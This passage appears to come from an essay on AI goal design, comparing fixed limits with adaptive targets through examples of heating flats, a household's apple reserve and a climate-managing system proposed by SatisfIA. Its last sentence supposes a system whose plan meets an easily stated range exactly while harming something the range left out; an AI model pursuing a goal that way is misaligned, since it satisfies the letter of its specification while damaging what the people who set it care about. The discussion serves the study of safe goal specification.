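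The objection is right that a bounded target needs something that does not move with it, but this fixed part can be easier to choose than the target itself. Suppose tenants in different flats need anything from 18 to 22 degrees. Any single fixed temperature would be wrong for most of them. With a target that learns each tenant's needs, the landlord could set limits of 17 and 24 degrees and would only have to know that nobody needs a temperature outside them. Setting the lower limit a degree too low would affect only flats whose targets fell that far, whereas an error of one degree in a single fixed temperature would affect every flat.

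This advantage disappears if the update rule is bad. In a draughty building, a floating target would fall to the lower limit in every flat, and a one-degree error in that limit would then affect all the tenants. Coarse limits are enough only when the update rule is reliable.

If the limits on an adaptive target change slowly, people have time to collect evidence before each change. A landlord who reviews a building's temperature limits once a year can look at a whole winter's fuel bills and illnesses, while a controller that updates every minute has only the latest readings. But limits that change slowly can still drift, for example if the landlord sets each year's lower limit at last year's average temperature.

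The fixed part can also be stated in terms that people find easier to judge. A household can say it wants five apples in reserve without knowing how many the robot should buy next Tuesday. SatisfIA suggests giving a climate-managing system the task of keeping warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output. More people could debate that range than could check the system's target for each year. But a range that is easy to state can leave out something important, and the system's plan could meet it exactly while harming what was left out.
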